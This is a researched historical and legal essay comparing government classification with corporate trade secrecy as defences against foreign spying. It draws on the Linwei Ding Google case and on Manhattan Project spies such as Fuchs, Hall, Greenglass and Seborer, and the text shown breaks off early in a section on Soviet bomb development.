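# Foreign espionage against classified weapons programs and against technology companies

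## Classification and trade secrecy as two defences against foreign spies

Governments steal technical secrets from each other's weapons programs and from companies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the Manhattan Project (the American program that built the first atomic bombs), gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb he was helping to design. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023, and was setting up his own company in China for part of that time, according to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.

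The two men got past different defences. Fuchs worked under classification, a government system that marks information as secret and limits it by law to cleared people who need it. Ding worked under trade secrecy, in which a company guards valuable information by its own means and the law punishes people who steal it. Each is a secrecy regime, meaning the rules, checks and penalties an organisation uses to keep technical knowledge from outsiders. To judge how well each has held up against foreign states, we first need to know what it demands of the people inside it.

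### How classification works

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current American rules for classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification from within the National Archives, confirms in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still defined the system in August 2026. To classify a document, an authorised official must first judge that disclosure would plausibly damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The official then picks a level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, or Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The face of the document shows the level, the official's identity, the reason for classification and a date or event for declassification. The agency also marks which passages are classified and which are not, so a person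 who handles the page can hardly claim later not to have known.

Information about nuclear weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data. Congress named it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which kept the Manhattan Project's controls in place, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the current definition as information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. A new idea about bomb design falls into the category as soon as somebody has it, even somebody outside government, without an official deciding to classify it. *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, describes the case of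 Keith Brueckner, who applied for three patents on laser fusion in 1969 while working with a private company. Weapons scientists had already had the same ideas, and the government told him that his work was classified.

Marking a document as classified protects it only if someone also controls who reads it. A security clearance is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. For Restricted Data, employers also have a duty. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2165*, a contractor must agree in writing not to give anyone access until federal investigators have reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the government has approved. Bernstein was investigated in the 1950s for a summer job at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. FBI agents talked to his friends and neighbours. He worried about a great-aunt who was a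 devoted communist sympathiser, but the agents either never came across her or thought her too eccentric to matter. Such investigations depend on what agents learn about a person's past, and the person's loyalties can change afterwards.

The executive order requires people with clearance to also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know" before they see classified information. The need-to-know rule is the legal form of compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information needed for their task. Wartime Los Alamos did this with coloured badges. Guards with yellow badges could enter technical areas but learned nothing classified, clerks with blue badges saw schedules and names, technicians and secretaries with red badges learned what their own jobs required, and white badges gave access to technical secrets to those who needed them. But Robert Oppenheimer,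 the laboratory's director, also started a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge, so compartmentalisation was weak among the people who knew most. Strict compartmentalisation can also hinder work. When Bernstein arrived in 1957, nobody told him or his office mate anything, including what they should be working on, so they did unrelated physics. For information under exceptional threat, the executive order lets a few senior officials create special access programs, which have short lists of members and stricter entry rules.

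Cleared people must also report on themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* sets out the duties under a government-wide directive of 2016. Staff and contractors must report contact with suspected foreign intelligence officers, close ties to foreign nationals, foreign bank accounts and any direct involvement in a foreign business, generally within five days. They need authorisation for private trips abroad, and must also report worrying signs in colleagues, such as unexplained affluence. The duty to report helps even though a real spy will not fill in the form honestly, because hiding a foreign business becomes a reason to take away someone's access long before anyone can prove a theft. Running a Chinese company on the side, as Ding did, would have been such a reason.

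A counterintelligence service backs up these protections by detecting and stopping foreign spies. In the United States, this is mainly the FBI's job. It can follow foreign intelligence officers, run double agents and, with a court's approval, tap telephones. Defectors and decoded foreign messages may also lead it to a spy whose employer suspects nothing.

### Private companies under government secrecy

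Private firms did much of the Manhattan Project's work. Kellex, a company formed for the purpose, designed the gaseous diffusion plant that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Union Carbide operated it. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Employees of all three companies worked under the Army's security rules.

The arrangement has since grown to cover more than one million cleared industry workers across 12,000 facilities, according to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors. The executive order's sanctions apply to contractors as well as officials, and to negligent as well as deliberate disclosure.

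The comparison here is between two secrecy regimes, which do not match the division between state and private employers because one company can operate under both. DuPont made plutonium under Army rules and kept its commercial chemical processes as trade secrets. Thefts should therefore be counted by the regime that protected the information, rather than by the type of employer. A hacker who copies unclassified engineering files from a missile manufacturer may do serious harm, but the theft is not a failure of classification.

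### What trade secrecy asks of a company

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) applies this to nearly any business, scientific or engineering information, in any form, including designs, processes and computer code. It does not list the measures required, and a jury decides after the theft whether the owner did enough. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, notes that prosecutors need not show that the secret never leaked. The "reasonable measures" test thus determines whether the law protects a secret, and a company can pass it with defences that a foreign intelligence service could soon get past.

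Companies restrict files to particular teams, have employees sign confidentiality agreements, and monitor their networks for unusual copying. They can buy background checks that cover criminal records and past jobs, but they cannot order a government background investigation, search intelligence files for an applicant's name, or tap the phone of a suspected foreign agent. They also have less freedom than classified programs in choosing whom to hire. Clearances go almost entirely to US citizens, while federal employment law generally forbids companies to reject applicants because of national origin.

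Companies also get some help from the government. The FBI investigates trade secret theft, and it investigated Ding. The main difference is that the government vets people in a classified program before they receive any documents, while at an ordinary company it usually gets involved after someone has noticed a loss.

Trade secret law also deliberately permits some ways of acquiring a company's knowledge. A foreign rival may buy a product and reverse engineer it, or discover the same information independently. A competitor may also hire an engineer for their own skills and talents, which are not trade secrets. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known, whereas classified information does not automatically lose its status when someone leaks it.

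### The Economic Espionage Act

Until 1996, federal prosecutors had no statute written for the theft of trade secrets from private firms, so they used laws on fraud and stolen property. The Economic Espionage Act of that year created two crimes and was meant to cover the full range of such thefts. The IT Law Wiki's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* quotes Congress's examples, which range from a foreign government using its spy service against a company to a disgruntled employee walking out with a diskette of engineering drawings.

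Section 1831 makes economic espionage a crime. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". The benefit can be of any kind, including military or political. A foreign instrumentality is any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned steelmaker counts, but a private Chinese start-up counts only if prosecutors can show that it has such a tie to the government.

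Section 1832 is ordinary trade secret theft, and no foreign government need be involved. The Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* lists four elements:

1. The defendant intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
2. The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.
3. The defendant intended or knew that the owner would suffer injury.
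4. The defendant knowingly stole, copied or received the information.

Section 1831 does not require injury to the owner (Congressional Research Service, 2014), but it is harder to prove in another way, because prosecutors must show what the thief had in mind about a foreign state. The maximum prison term is 15 years per count under section 1831 and 10 under section 1832. Under either section, prosecutors can win a conviction for attempt or conspiracy even if the documents contained no real trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed they did.

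In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts under section 1831, which covers espionage, and seven under section 1832, which covers theft. In August, the trial judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit China's government, but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A tally of section 1831 convictions therefore includes only cases in which prosecutors could prove such intent or knowledge. If a thief sells designs to a private firm and the firm later hands them to a ministry, the case may be counted under section 1832 or not at all.

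### Four measures

Comparing a wartime laboratory with a software company takes some common yardsticks, and the same four apply to every case.

Penetration means that someone got protected information out to a foreign state, either through a network intrusion or through an insider, a person with authorised access who takes or passes on secrets. Cases like Ding's are hard to classify. He defeated Google's controls, but no court has upheld a finding that he did it for a state. It seems best to count such cases as failures of the regime, but separately from proven state operations.

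Detection delay is the time between the first theft and its discovery by the victim or the authorities. Arrest and indictment dates are poor substitutes for the discovery date, because an arrest or indictment can come much later. Any average leaves out undiscovered spies, who have no discovery date, so both regimes probably look faster at detecting theft than they are.

The third measure is what the thief took. Page counts are a weak guide, since one accurate drawing may matter more than a thousand pages of routine files. It also matters whether the theft included what is hardest to obtain. Bernstein argues that the information needed to make a nuclear weapon has long been in circulation and that the fissile material is much harder to get.

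Value to the recipient is the time or money the receiving state saved, or the mistakes it avoided, compared with what its own people would have managed without the information. This is the hardest of the four to establish, and the owner's decision to keep something secret does not establish it. The United States classified its research on controlled fusion until 1958. When American, British and Soviet scientists then presented their work in Geneva, Bernstein recalled, the Russians had more to teach the others than to learn from them.

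### Why the two records are unequal

Much of the early history of nuclear espionage is now public through both American and Soviet records. The executive order sets declassification dates, normally no more than 25 years ahead. The United States released decoded Soviet spy cables from the 1940s in 1995, and Russian archives partly opened after the Soviet Union collapsed. Historians can therefore name spies whom nobody caught at the time, and can sometimes see how Soviet scientists used what the spies gave them.

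Declassification is only partial, because the order allows longer secrecy for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and for the identities of human sources, two things historians of espionage would most like to see. When Bernstein asked for his own clearance file years later, it arrived almost entirely blacked out. Recent thefts from weapons programs are even harder to study, because the official assessments of them tend to be classified too.

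Thefts from companies become public mostly when prosecutors charge someone. A company may never notice a loss, or may prefer not to tell its customers and shareholders. The states that receive the material today keep their files closed, although some Soviet and East German records of industrial spying have survived. A trial can describe a theft in great detail without establishing whether any government used the stolen material. The number of known spies is therefore an unreliable way to compare companies with weapons programs, because decades of archival work have added uncaught spies to the Manhattan Project's total, and nobody has been able to do the same work for most companies.

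## How Soviet spies entered the Manhattan Project

*Soviet Atomic Espionage*, published in April 1951 by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, named three people with direct access to the wartime bomb project who had definitely passed secrets to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, the Army machinist David Greenglass, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada. It also listed Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled behind the Iron Curtain in 1950, although nobody could show that he had spied. Of these, only Fuchs and Greenglass had worked at Los Alamos. Historians now count four spies there and several more at other sites. The latest name became public in 2019, and the list may still be incomplete.

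### Cables, confessions and Soviet files

The longer list comes mostly from three kinds of source, the first of which is Soviet telegrams. Intelligence officers in wartime New York sent Moscow enciphered reports by ordinary cable, and the US government collected copies. On 1 February 1943 the Army's Signal Intelligence Service began a small secret effort, later called Venona, to read them.

The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019) explains how the cipher worked. A clerk replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a page of a one-time pad that the recipient also had. Nobody can break the cipher if each page is used for only one message, but the Soviet centre that made the pads apparently reused some. When two messages share a page, subtracting one from the other cancels the random numbers and leaves the difference between the two coded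 texts, which analysts can work on. They still had to reconstruct the codebook, and it took until 1946 to read parts of messages sent in 1944.

A decrypted cable is good evidence of what Soviet officers told Moscow about a source at the time. It seldom shows everything the source handed over, because the documents went by courier. It usually gives a covername, and many covernames remain unidentified. Coverage is also uneven. Analysts could read 49 percent of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent of those from 1942. (Historians generally use the name KGB for the Soviet civilian intelligence service, though it had other names in those years.) The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, barely appears. Only one of the 49 translations about atomic espionage that the US government released in July 1995 was a GRU message.

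Confessions supply much of what the cables lack, including meeting places, couriers and the contents of packages, and prosecutors could use them in court. But a spy who confesses may have reasons to distort the account. In an extract from his 1950 statement, published by Britain's National Archives as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs doubted that he could do anything that might give away his intermediaries. The historian John Earl Haynes says in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* that Fuchs was less open about his later spying in England than about the Manhattan Project. Nunn May admitted writing a general report on atomic energy for the Soviets, but claimed that most of it was about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee pointed out that he had seen far more than anyone had published even by 1951.

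The third source is the KGB's own files, which the journalist Alexander Vassiliev gained access to and copied from after the Soviet collapse. His notebooks, which became public in 2009, hold more than a thousand pages of extracts and summaries. They can link a covername to a person and show what headquarters wanted from a source, but they contain only what Vassiliev chose to copy, and he saw nothing comparable from the GRU. Material from former Soviet officers needs even more care. In the early 1990s, KGB memoirs described a Los Alamos spy called Perseus. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) concludes that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Theodore Hall, a real spy who was still alive and had not yet been exposed.

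### Klaus Fuchs and the British assurance

Fuchs had been a communist in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. He was cleared to work on Tube Alloys, the British atomic project, from 1941, according to the British government's history blog, in *What's the Context?* (2020). Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, at first had instructions to tell him as little as possible. Peierls later wrote that Fuchs got full clearance and started in May 1941. An independent researcher's blog post, Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, disputes the order of events, because Peierls admitted elsewhere that he had to wait for the clearance, and the process took months. British officials also knew that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a communist, but they could not check the claim, which came from the secret police of an enemy country.

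The Americans relied on that British decision. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 made the United States, Britain and Canada partners in atomic work but did not specify how each would vet its people. Britain then gave the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge of the project, written assurances that Fuchs, Nunn May and Pontecorvo were loyal. The District did not ask for the evidence behind them because the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. An American investigation of Fuchs would have been difficult, since he had spent most of his life in Germany, but a request for the British file might have revealed the Gestapo's claim.

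Few people in the project had wider access than Fuchs. In New York in 1944, he was one of three British scientists with full access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium that Oak Ridge later relied on. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, joined the theoretical division and stayed until June 1946. The Joint Committee concluded that the laboratory had withheld nothing from him. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend meetings that involved more than one division, and he had a reputation for following security rules scrupulously.

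Klaus Fuchs was already spying for the Soviets when he arrived in America. The British National Archives' catalogue entry *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to the Soviets to 1942, but Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* cites a Soviet file that puts his first delivery in September 1941. The GRU ran him in Britain and handed him to the KGB when he left for America. In February 1944 he met Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a KGB courier. The GRU had arranged for Fuchs to carry a book and a tennis ball, and for his contact to wear gloves and hold a third glove, so that they could recognize each other. KGB officers thought the arrangement ridiculous, but it worked. The KGB lost track of Fuchs for some months when he moved to Los Alamos, because nobody had told them where he was going, and found him again through his sister.

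Fuchs gave the Soviets extensive written figures on gaseous diffusion and bomb design. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that his material on the bomb was "of great value". It covered the explosive method of setting off the weapon and included the first information New York had sent on separating uranium electromagnetically. Historians dispute how much time he saved the Soviet program, but they agree that his material was the best any known spy delivered.

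Soviet cables decrypted in the Venona project eventually exposed Fuchs, whom they called first REST and then CHARLES. One from June 1944 mentioned MSN-12, a report on gaseous diffusion that Fuchs had written. Peierls also fitted many of the clues, but another cable showed that CHARLES had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister in late 1944. Fuchs had visited Chicago then, while Peierls had stayed in Los Alamos. The FBI settled on Fuchs in the summer of 1949 and told MI5, the British security service. By then he was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory, and had kept spying there. MI5 could not use the cables in court without revealing that the Americans had read them, so it needed a confession. Fuchs denied everything at first but confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years on 1 March.

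### Why nobody prosecuted Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him to the Manhattan Project. He was a communist, but he learned what the project was only after he reached Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb as a junior physicist. While on leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, he made contact with Soviet intelligence after some effort and offered his help. He handed over a report on the laboratory and the names of its leading scientists. A college roommate, also a communist, made the first courier trip to New Mexico to collect more.

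The KGB gave Hall, who was 19, the covername MLAD, Russian for "youngster". The name hinted at his age, and a cable from November 1944 included his real name, so he was among the easiest spies to recognise once analysts could read the messages. American investigators had identified him by 1951, but he was never charged.

Without the decrypted Soviet cables, the government had too little evidence to prosecute Hall, according to OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a US Energy Department history, and officials considered the code-breaking too valuable to reveal at a trial. Fuchs and Greenglass had dealt with Gold, who told the FBI everything he knew, but Hall had used other couriers, so Gold could not testify against him. The historian Alex Wellerstein suggests in *Why spy?* (2015) that the FBI was also content to leave Hall alone because he no longer had access to weapons work.

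Keeping Venona secret thus protected Hall, who had passed information about the bomb to the Soviets. It did much less to stop the Soviets from learning about Venona. Bill Weisband, a KGB agent, worked in the Russian section at the code-breakers' headquarters from 1945, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer spying for Moscow, received summaries of the translations from 1949. The American public did not see the translations until 1995. In 1997 Hall came close to admitting that he had spied, and he died two years later.

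### Three technicians in uniform

The Army needed skilled workers for the project and found them among its draftees. It put soldiers with technical training into a Special Engineering Detachment and sent them to the project's sites. At least three of them were, or became, Soviet spies.

David Greenglass joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16. He dropped out of engineering studies and became a machinist. The Army drafted him and assigned him to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944. He worked there on moulds for the high-explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the plutonium core until it explodes. He did not know he was helping to build an atomic bomb until his wife, Ruth, told him.

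Ruth Greenglass had learned that her husband, David, was working on the atomic bomb from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a large network of engineers spying for the KGB and recognised the project from what his Soviet contacts had told him. Army counterintelligence already knew that Rosenberg was a Communist Party member, so a visit from him might have attracted attention, while one from Greenglass's wife did not. Greenglass agreed to help, and his recruitment was completed while he was on leave in New York in the winter of 1944–45. He passed on sketches and descriptions of the lens moulds, the names of scientists and of possible recruits, and a diagram of the bomb. He received $850 for this while he was in the Army.

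Greenglass was caught because he shared a courier with Fuchs. Gold was going to New Mexico to see Fuchs, and his KGB superiors had no one else available, so they told him to collect information from Greenglass on the same trip. Five years later, on 22 May 1950, Fuchs identified Gold from a photograph for the FBI, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gold could not explain a map of Santa Fe he had kept at home, and he confessed. He did not remember Greenglass's name but described an Army sergeant and an apartment in Albuquerque, which Ruth Greenglass had rented. David Greenglass confessed in June and named Julius Rosenberg, and a jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg the following March.

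George Koval was a trained agent before he reached the project. Born in the United States to communist parents, he moved with them to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s, took an engineering degree in Moscow and joined the GRU. The GRU sent him back to the United States later in the decade under his real name, with a cover story for the missing years. Haynes thinks it wanted him for industrial spying and that he reached the atomic project by luck. The Army drafted him, noticed his excellent test scores, gave him wartime engineering training and posted him to radiation safety work at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio. He had left his Moscow degree off his forms.

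Koval spied for the GRU until the Army discharged him in 1946, but what he gave it remains largely unknown. The GRU decided that he was vulnerable and brought him back to Moscow later in the 1940s. The FBI learned of his spying only years later, and the public learned of him in 2007, when Russia honoured him posthumously. His American birth and native English were poor evidence of loyalty, and a serious check on where he had been between about 1933 and 1938 might have stopped him.

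Oscar Seborer, a New Yorker from a communist family, was studying electrical engineering at Ohio State University when he joined the Army in October 1942. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. He worked there until 1946, in a unit developing the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, and helped with measurements for the first nuclear test. Nobody has established exactly what he gave the Soviets. Isidore Needleman, the communist lawyer who was his intermediary, claimed that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But according to a 1947 KGB message, Seborer's spy group had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that both could be true if he had mainly served the GRU before the KGB took over the group in 1945.

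After the war, security reviewers worried about Seborer's communist associations, but none of them suspected espionage. In 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy sonar laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk, but a loyalty board overturned the decision. He moved to another Navy office, where an officer who knew him reported him again. When he resigned in June 1951, he was the only man in his unit without a clearance. The next month he sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. They reached East Germany in 1952 and later settled in Moscow.

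The first hint of this came in November 1954, when Jack Childs, an FBI informant inside the American Communist Party, heard a Canadian party official ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer". Over the next year Needleman told Childs more, sometimes writing names on paper and then burning it, and an FBI microphone in his office picked up part of the story. The bureau could not investigate too openly without endangering Childs, its best source on the party, and Seborer was already out of reach. He died in Moscow in 2015.

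Klehr and Haynes pieced together the case against Seborer in 2019 from a few dozen pages among tens of thousands of released FBI files. They matched these pages to an entry in Vassiliev's notebooks about a source called "Godsend", one of three brothers, who had worked at Los Alamos and was probably at university in 1947. Moscow wanted to know if he could return to the laboratory, and Seborer had applied for a civilian job there in May 1947. No single source would have been enough, because Venona had missed his group, the notebooks lacked his real name, and he never confessed.

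### Spies outside Los Alamos

Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and a communist, took a job at Rosenberg's urging with Kellex, the company designing the gaseous diffusion plant. He helped design facilities at Oak Ridge from an office in New York and never worked at a project laboratory. In June 1944 the New York KGB reported sending Moscow two secret plans of a plant from a source it called FOGEL, later PERS. The National Security Agency's history still describes PERS as unidentified, but Vassiliev's notebooks show that he was McNutt. The KGB wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused because he had a family and had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York.

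McNutt's case is evidence against classification, since Kellex worked under the Army's rules. It also shows that a state trying to learn how to enrich uranium did not need a spy inside Oak Ridge.

Alan Nunn May joined the British project in 1942 and its Canadian branch in January 1943. Britain vouched for him, as it did for Fuchs. Soviet military officers in Ottawa knew he was a communist and an atomic scientist, and sought him out. He had visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of building the plutonium reactors at Hanford. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer a written report and tiny samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. That autumn Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy, defected with papers that led investigators to Nunn May. British authorities arrested him in 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

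### How long detection took

The date a security service identified a spy is listed separately below from the date the public found out. For Hall and Seborer, these dates are more than forty years apart.

| Spy | First passed secrets | Identified by a security service | Approximate delay | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 or 1942 | Summer 1949 | 7–8 years | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Autumn 1944 | By 1951 | Up to 7 years | 1995 |
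| David Greenglass | Winter 1944–45 | June 1950 | 5½ years | 1950 |
| George Koval | By 1946 | Years after he left the project | Unknown | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | By about 1945 | 1954–55 | About 10 years | 2019 |
| Russell McNutt | 1944 | None known | Unknown | 2009 |
| Alan Nunn May | 1945 | Autumn 1945 | Under a year | 1946 |

In the cases where the source is known, investigators got their lead from a decrypted cable, a defector, another spy's confession or an informant in the Communist Party, not from workplace guards, badge checks or supervisors. Except for Fuchs, who was still working on British atomic secrets in 1949, the spies had already left the project when investigators identified them. Finding Greenglass in 1950 let the government punish him and break up Rosenberg's network, but the government could not recover the information he had taken five years earlier.

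The table omits anyone known only by a covername, and GRU sources are especially likely to be missing. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that historians know almost nothing about the GRU's atomic operations beyond a few fragments such as Koval's story.

### How badly did security fail?

Wellerstein observes that the security forces of General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, tapped telephones, read mail and snooped but caught no spy at Los Alamos. They also did not know that they were failing. The project's internal history, written in 1944, the year Fuchs was meeting Gold in New York, concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reported this from a page that the Energy Department had just declassified. The same page praised agents who had posed as gamblers, exterminators,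 electricians and, in one case for more than two years, a hotel clerk.

Soviet spies got through partly because the Army vetted project staff itself and kept the FBI out of the job until 1947. For some time it did not tell the bureau that the project existed. Officials were also looking mainly for German agents. In Haynes's account, Soviet espionage ranked fourth among their concerns, behind German, Japanese and Italian. A background investigation should have found Greenglass's membership of the Young Communist League, but tens of thousands of people had to start work quickly and the Soviet Union was an ally.

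Security worked better at some other sites. In 1943 Joseph Weinberg, a project physicist at Berkeley, brought notes to Steve Nelson, a local Communist Party organiser, and offered to help the Soviet Union. The FBI had bugged Nelson's house, and the project dropped Weinberg. The chemist Clarence Hiskey had been passing information to the GRU for perhaps a year or more when FBI agents saw him in Chicago with Arthur Adams, a Soviet officer living illegally in the United States. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe how the FBI and Army intelligence identified Hiskey and watched Adams years before the public heard of any atomic spy. The Army activated Hiskey's reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war.

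These cases would not show up in a count of convictions. In 1951 the Joint Committee still listed the allegations against Weinberg and Hiskey as unproven in court. Counterintelligence officers wanted to stop the loss of secrets and needed only enough suspicion to move someone, which meant they could remove innocent people too. In 1944 FBI and Army teams, each unaware of the other, followed the chemist Martin Kamen to lunch with a KGB officer posing as a Soviet diplomat, and ran into each other at the restaurant door. The project fired Kamen. He later testified that he and the officer had discussed only nuclear medicine, and Haynes thinks that may well be true.

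Other Soviet approaches failed for reasons that had little to do with security. In 1942 Moscow sent its New York officers a list of leading atomic scientists to cultivate, but they never made successful contact with any of them. They pursued Robert Oppenheimer until 1945 without success. Oppenheimer told Army security that a friend had urged him to meet a go-between for the Soviets, though he gave several versions of the story. The KGB had little success in America from 1941 to 1943. Its luck changed in 1944, when Fuchs arrived with a British guarantee, Hall volunteered, and the Army happened to send Greenglass to Los Alamos.

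Compartmentalisation also limited what some of the spies could take. About 200,000 people worked on the three countries' atomic projects, and the Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping, vital information. Greenglass could offer much less. When a Soviet official asked him for a mathematical formula describing the explosive lenses, he could not supply it. After Gold visited both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, his superior sent him back to Fuchs but decided that another visit to Greenglass was not worthwhile. Greenglass's limits had as much to do with his education as with compartmentalisation, since his testimony indicated that he could learn things far beyond his assigned work.

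How much Seborer knew is also disputed. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that he had probably known more than the other three Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial part in the Soviet copy of the bomb. In *Oscar Seborer* (2020), the laboratory historian Alan Carr rejected both claims after going through the records of the groups Seborer had worked in. Seborer was a low-ranking technician and almost certainly not a member of the scientific staff, so the rules entitled him only to the information his job required. That included the firing circuit, some measurement techniques and perhaps some knowledge of how to assemble the weapon. Carr doubts he could have seen the lens designs and thinks he would have known nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium. He rates Seborer's access as roughly equal in value to Greenglass's. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth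 atomic spy* (2021) takes the same position.

The newspaper had relied on letters from 1956, when the FBI asked what Seborer could have learned. Ralph Carlisle Smith, a wartime veteran of the laboratory, replied that someone with even limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have worked out the basic principle of implosion from information in Seborer's last division. Carr is right that this falls well short of being able to design a bomb. But his argument depends on what Seborer was allowed to see, and a spy may look at more than that. Smith also confirmed that staff could leave safes open during working hours if an authorised person was watching them. Carr found nothing about Seborer's work at Oak Ridge. Compartmentalisation probably kept Seborer's contribution small, but this evidence does not establish what he actually took.

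None of this applied to Fuchs, whose work gave him a need to know nearly everything. The project depended on vetting for people with such broad access, and in his case it took Britain's word that he was trustworthy.

Groves's security forces had worried most about Germany, and they appear to have been much more successful against German spying than against Soviet spying. One of the two main pieces of evidence examined in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) is the transcripts from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British secretly recorded ten captured German nuclear scientists. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, one of the leaders of the German effort, at first suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his own side. The transcripts are incomplete evidence, since some of the men said very little and they may have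 suspected the microphones. Heisenberg also recalled that an informant in Switzerland had reported a new American heavy water plant, so a little information had reached Germany.

The other is a February 1945 memo by J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director. German intelligence had sent questions to a radio station in America that it believed its own agent was running, but the FBI controlled the station. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories used large amounts of uranium and how they coated uranium rods. Wellerstein thinks these look like questions from someone trying to build a small reactor. The questioner did not ask about enriching uranium and seemed unaware that the Americans were already running enormous reactors at Hanford, which used graphite instead of heavy water.

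Groves's secrecy only partly explains why German spies failed to penetrate the project, because German intelligence was also poor. The FBI had turned its radio operator and read what its agents sent home. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and inferred that there must be a secret program. German scientists missed this clue, although anyone with access to a library could have found it. The Soviet Union could also draw on communists who were already inside the project or about to join it, some of whom volunteered. Germany had no such volunteers among the physicists, many of whom, like Fuchs, had fled from Hitler.

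## How much time the stolen bomb secrets saved the Soviet Union

On 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at a test site in Kazakhstan. The bomb used plutonium and copied the American design that Fuchs had described to the KGB. The spies undoubtedly helped, but it is much harder to say when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without them.

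A fair estimate of the time saved compares the actual Soviet program with one that lacked only what the spies delivered. Soviet scientists would still have had their own physics, the news that the bomb worked, the American government's published account of the Manhattan Project, and the uranium and specialists that Soviet search teams found in Germany.

The shock in Washington is a poor guide to how much time the spies saved, because it mostly reflected how badly American planners had guessed. They had assumed that the Soviet Union was about a decade from a usable weapon, according to the foreword to Shamberg (2001), *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Even with the spies' help, the Soviet bomb came two years later than planned. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the project, had originally promised it in 1947. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the work, had to tell Stalin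 that they would miss the date, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

### What Kurchatov did with the stolen papers

The first important document to reach Moscow, in October 1941, was the report of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists whose government had asked them whether a bomb was possible. They concluded that one would take about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium and two or three years of work. The Soviet government did nothing with the report for a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Beria suspected a trap because his British sources seemed too good to be true.

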